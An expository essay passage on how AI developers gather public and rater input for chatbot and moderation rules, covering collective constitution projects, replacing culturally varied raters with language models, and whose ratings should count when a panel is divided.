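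With more detailed information about raters, designers can rely less on stereotypes, but collecting it threatens the raters' privacy. To put gay raters on a jury, a designer needs a record of who is gay, and an outsider might identify a rater by matching that record with other data. Gordon and colleagues suggest warning raters about this risk before they take part. A user setting such as "hide complaints about immigrants" reveals less than a profile that lists the user's nationality, religion and politics, though it may still hint at them.

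### Where personal settings stop working

Personal settings work well for matters of taste, such as whether an answer has tables. They don't fully protect an immigrant from the forum comment, because her neighbours can still read it after she hides it, and some may start to treat her as unwelcome. A user who asks a chatbot for a neighbour's address also shouldn't get to decide alone how much danger the neighbour faces. Somebody has to write a rule for such cases that applies to everyone.

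### Public input into written rules

AI companies have experimented with asking the public to help write a chatbot's rules. In 2023 Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, and the Collective Intelligence Project had about 1,000 Americans propose rules and vote on them. They kept the rules that won support across groups of people with different opinions, and trained a model to follow them. The paper *Collective Constitutional AI* reports that this model showed less social bias on a standard test than a model trained on Anthropic's own rules, and was about as capable. However, this selection leaves out the most divisive proposals, where a designer most needs an answer.

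OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a similar effort to revise the Model Spec, the company's written rules for its models. About 1,000 people in 19 countries read questions on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained their choices. A language model ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, and people agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

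The researchers turned these disagreements into proposed changes in two ways. In one, a language model looked for patterns, drafted new wording, and checked whether it would bring the rankings closer together. In the other, a researcher read the responses and wrote the proposals. For instance, only the researcher noticed that participants wanted the model to recognise indirect signs that a user was suicidal. OpenAI then adopted some proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest.

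The public therefore advised OpenAI but did not make the final decisions. OpenAI acknowledges that it did not check the final proposals with the participants, so it may have misunderstood what they wanted. Participants compared answers to particular questions and may not have considered wider effects, such as the risk of mass political manipulation. This round focused on preferences that people shared. Where they disagreed, OpenAI suggests that future models could have several sets of default rules.

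*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) uses this project's data to examine why people preferred particular answers. Participants had ranked the answers and rated criteria for a good answer from −10 to 10, and they could add their own criteria. The full collection has about 15,000 criteria for 986 questions. A shorter version usually keeps four highly rated criteria per question that don't conflict.

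In one question, a manager who thinks women are too emotional to lead asks how to legally avoid hiring them. On average, participants approved of both a clear moral objection to discrimination and a neutral, non-judgemental tone. The shorter list contains neither. Its instructions are to challenge sexist stereotypes, warn about legal risks, point out the business advantages of women leaders and avoid encouraging men-only adverts. This list is easier to apply, but it no longer shows how much moral criticism people wanted. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the shorter lists often reflect the dominant views among participants.

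When 982 people ranked new answers to 140 of the questions, they preferred the answer that scored higher on the criteria in a little over 60% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. The criteria matched the crowd's average ranking better, ordering about 75% of pairs correctly, but an average is less useful to a designer who wants to satisfy people with unusual preferences.

Moral Graph Elicitation, which *VALUEFLOW* (2026) summarises, uses interviews instead of rankings. A language model helps to interview people about what matters in a particular situation, and the method then combines their answers into a set of values that the participants endorse. This could resolve some apparent conflicts by showing that people had different situations in mind, but people who pictured the same situation may still disagree.

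In March 2026 OpenAI said it was still investing in collective alignment.

### Language models in place of raters

Recruiting a varied panel for every disputed item is expensive, so developers would like to use language models instead of human raters. Saakyan and colleagues tested whether models could predict the majority verdict of people from each quadrant of the Inglehart-Welzel cultural map. They trained two small models on people's ratings and prompted two others, Gemini-3 Flash and GPT-5 Nano, to answer as raters from each quadrant.

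On two of the three datasets, the models did better than a rule that always answered "unsafe". They did not consistently beat that rule on D3CODE, the only dataset with ratings from all four quadrants. They had particular trouble with the secular, survival quadrant and the traditional, self-expression quadrant. Saakyan and colleagues advise against replacing culturally varied raters with language models. All four models were small or built for speed, so the results don't show how well the strongest models of late 2026 would do. The verdicts also often came from only a few people, so they depended partly on who happened to be on the panel, which no model can predict.

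The researchers had more success using a model to choose which comments to send to a wider panel. They trained two models to distinguish 485 comments that people from only one quadrant found unsafe from 485 that every quadrant found safe. The better model reached an F1 of 0.72, only slightly above the 0.67 that flagging every comment would score on such an evenly divided set. The improvement was only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.044).

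The tool could still save work. Suppose its precision and recall were both 0.72, so it wrongly flagged 28% of the safe comments. In D3CODE as a whole, about 109 comments in every 1,000 are culturally sensitive by this definition. If the other 891 were as easy to recognise as the safe ones in the test, the tool would flag about 330 comments, including 78 of the 109. Choosing 330 comments at random would catch only 36. In practice the tool would probably raise more false alarms, because many of the other comments are considered unsafe by several quadrants.

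The model may be detecting borderline comments rather than cultural differences, since a small panel is most likely to split by chance when a comment is borderline. A designer might not mind, because both kinds of comment need more raters.

### Whose ratings should count?

A wider panel will often remain divided. One view is that everyone's rating should then have equal weight. A rule about offensive comments affects the people who write them as well as the people they hurt, and equal weight means that a company doesn't have to decide whose opinions matter more. But it also lets a large majority outvote a minority on the comments that concern the minority most. It is also unclear who "everyone" should include. About a third of the people OpenAI surveyed lived in the United States, which has about 4% of the world's population.

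Another view is that the people a comment affects should have more say. A wrong decision harms them, and standpoint theory gives reasons to think they often understand such comments better. Ten of the 16 moderators in Gordon and colleagues' study gave priority to groups targeted in the sample comments. Giving these groups more say doesn't necessarily mean removing more comments, because for several of the groups in Suvarna and colleagues' dataset, in-group raters saw less harm than outsiders did.

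It is hard to decide who is affected and how much extra weight to give them. A resident who loses the right to complain about his street is affected too. Members of the same group also disagree, so a developer who picks only a few of them may unknowingly determine the answer.

The most controversial view is that ratings based on prejudice should not count at all. If a rater calls an insult harmless because he thinks immigrants deserve it, he is not estimating how much harm it does. Counting his rating would let the hostility that a filter is supposed to restrain influence what the filter removes. Gordon and colleagues similarly warn that a jury of racists will produce a racist model.

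To exclude prejudiced raters, a developer has to decide what counts as prejudice. One option is to exclude people who score high on a questionnaire about racist beliefs, who do tend to rate anti-Black posts as less offensive. But in the study by Sap and colleagues, scores on the questionnaire had a correlation of 0.70 with conservatism. If both follow a bell curve, excluding the quarter of raters with the highest scores would remove about 60% of the most conservative quarter and only 2% of the most liberal quarter. The filter would also discard the excluded raters' judgements of everything else, such as swearing. Conservatives who see the questionnaire as a test of their politics would have good reason to distrust the result.

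Developers could also exclude people less openly, by choosing a jury they expect to agree with them. Three of the 16 moderators came close to choosing jurors by their verdict, because they considered whether a group was likely to call a comment toxic when other groups did.

Testing for double standards seems fairer than excluding raters for their beliefs. A designer could ask the same rater to judge "before the new families moved in" and "before the rich retirees moved in", some time apart. If the rater objects to only one, the reason may be prejudice, but it may also be that the two groups aren't equally vulnerable.

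Much of the dispute is easier to resolve if the designer collects a separate rating for each question. People who have been targets of abuse are the best source on what a phrase implies and how much it hurts. They have no special authority on how much hurt justifies removing a comment, and there is a strong case for giving everyone who has to live with the rule an equal say in that decision. Prejudice can still influence either answer, but a written rule can at least disallow reasons such as "they deserve it" without excluding the people who hold them.

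Whoever sets these weights can still get them wrong or choose them to suit the company. Gordon and colleagues therefore propose that companies publish the make-up of their juries and let people affected by the decisions challenge it, as lawyers in American courts can object to the improper removal of a juror. They also warn that a company could use a jury to avoid blame for its moderation decisions, and argue that the company should remain accountable for them.
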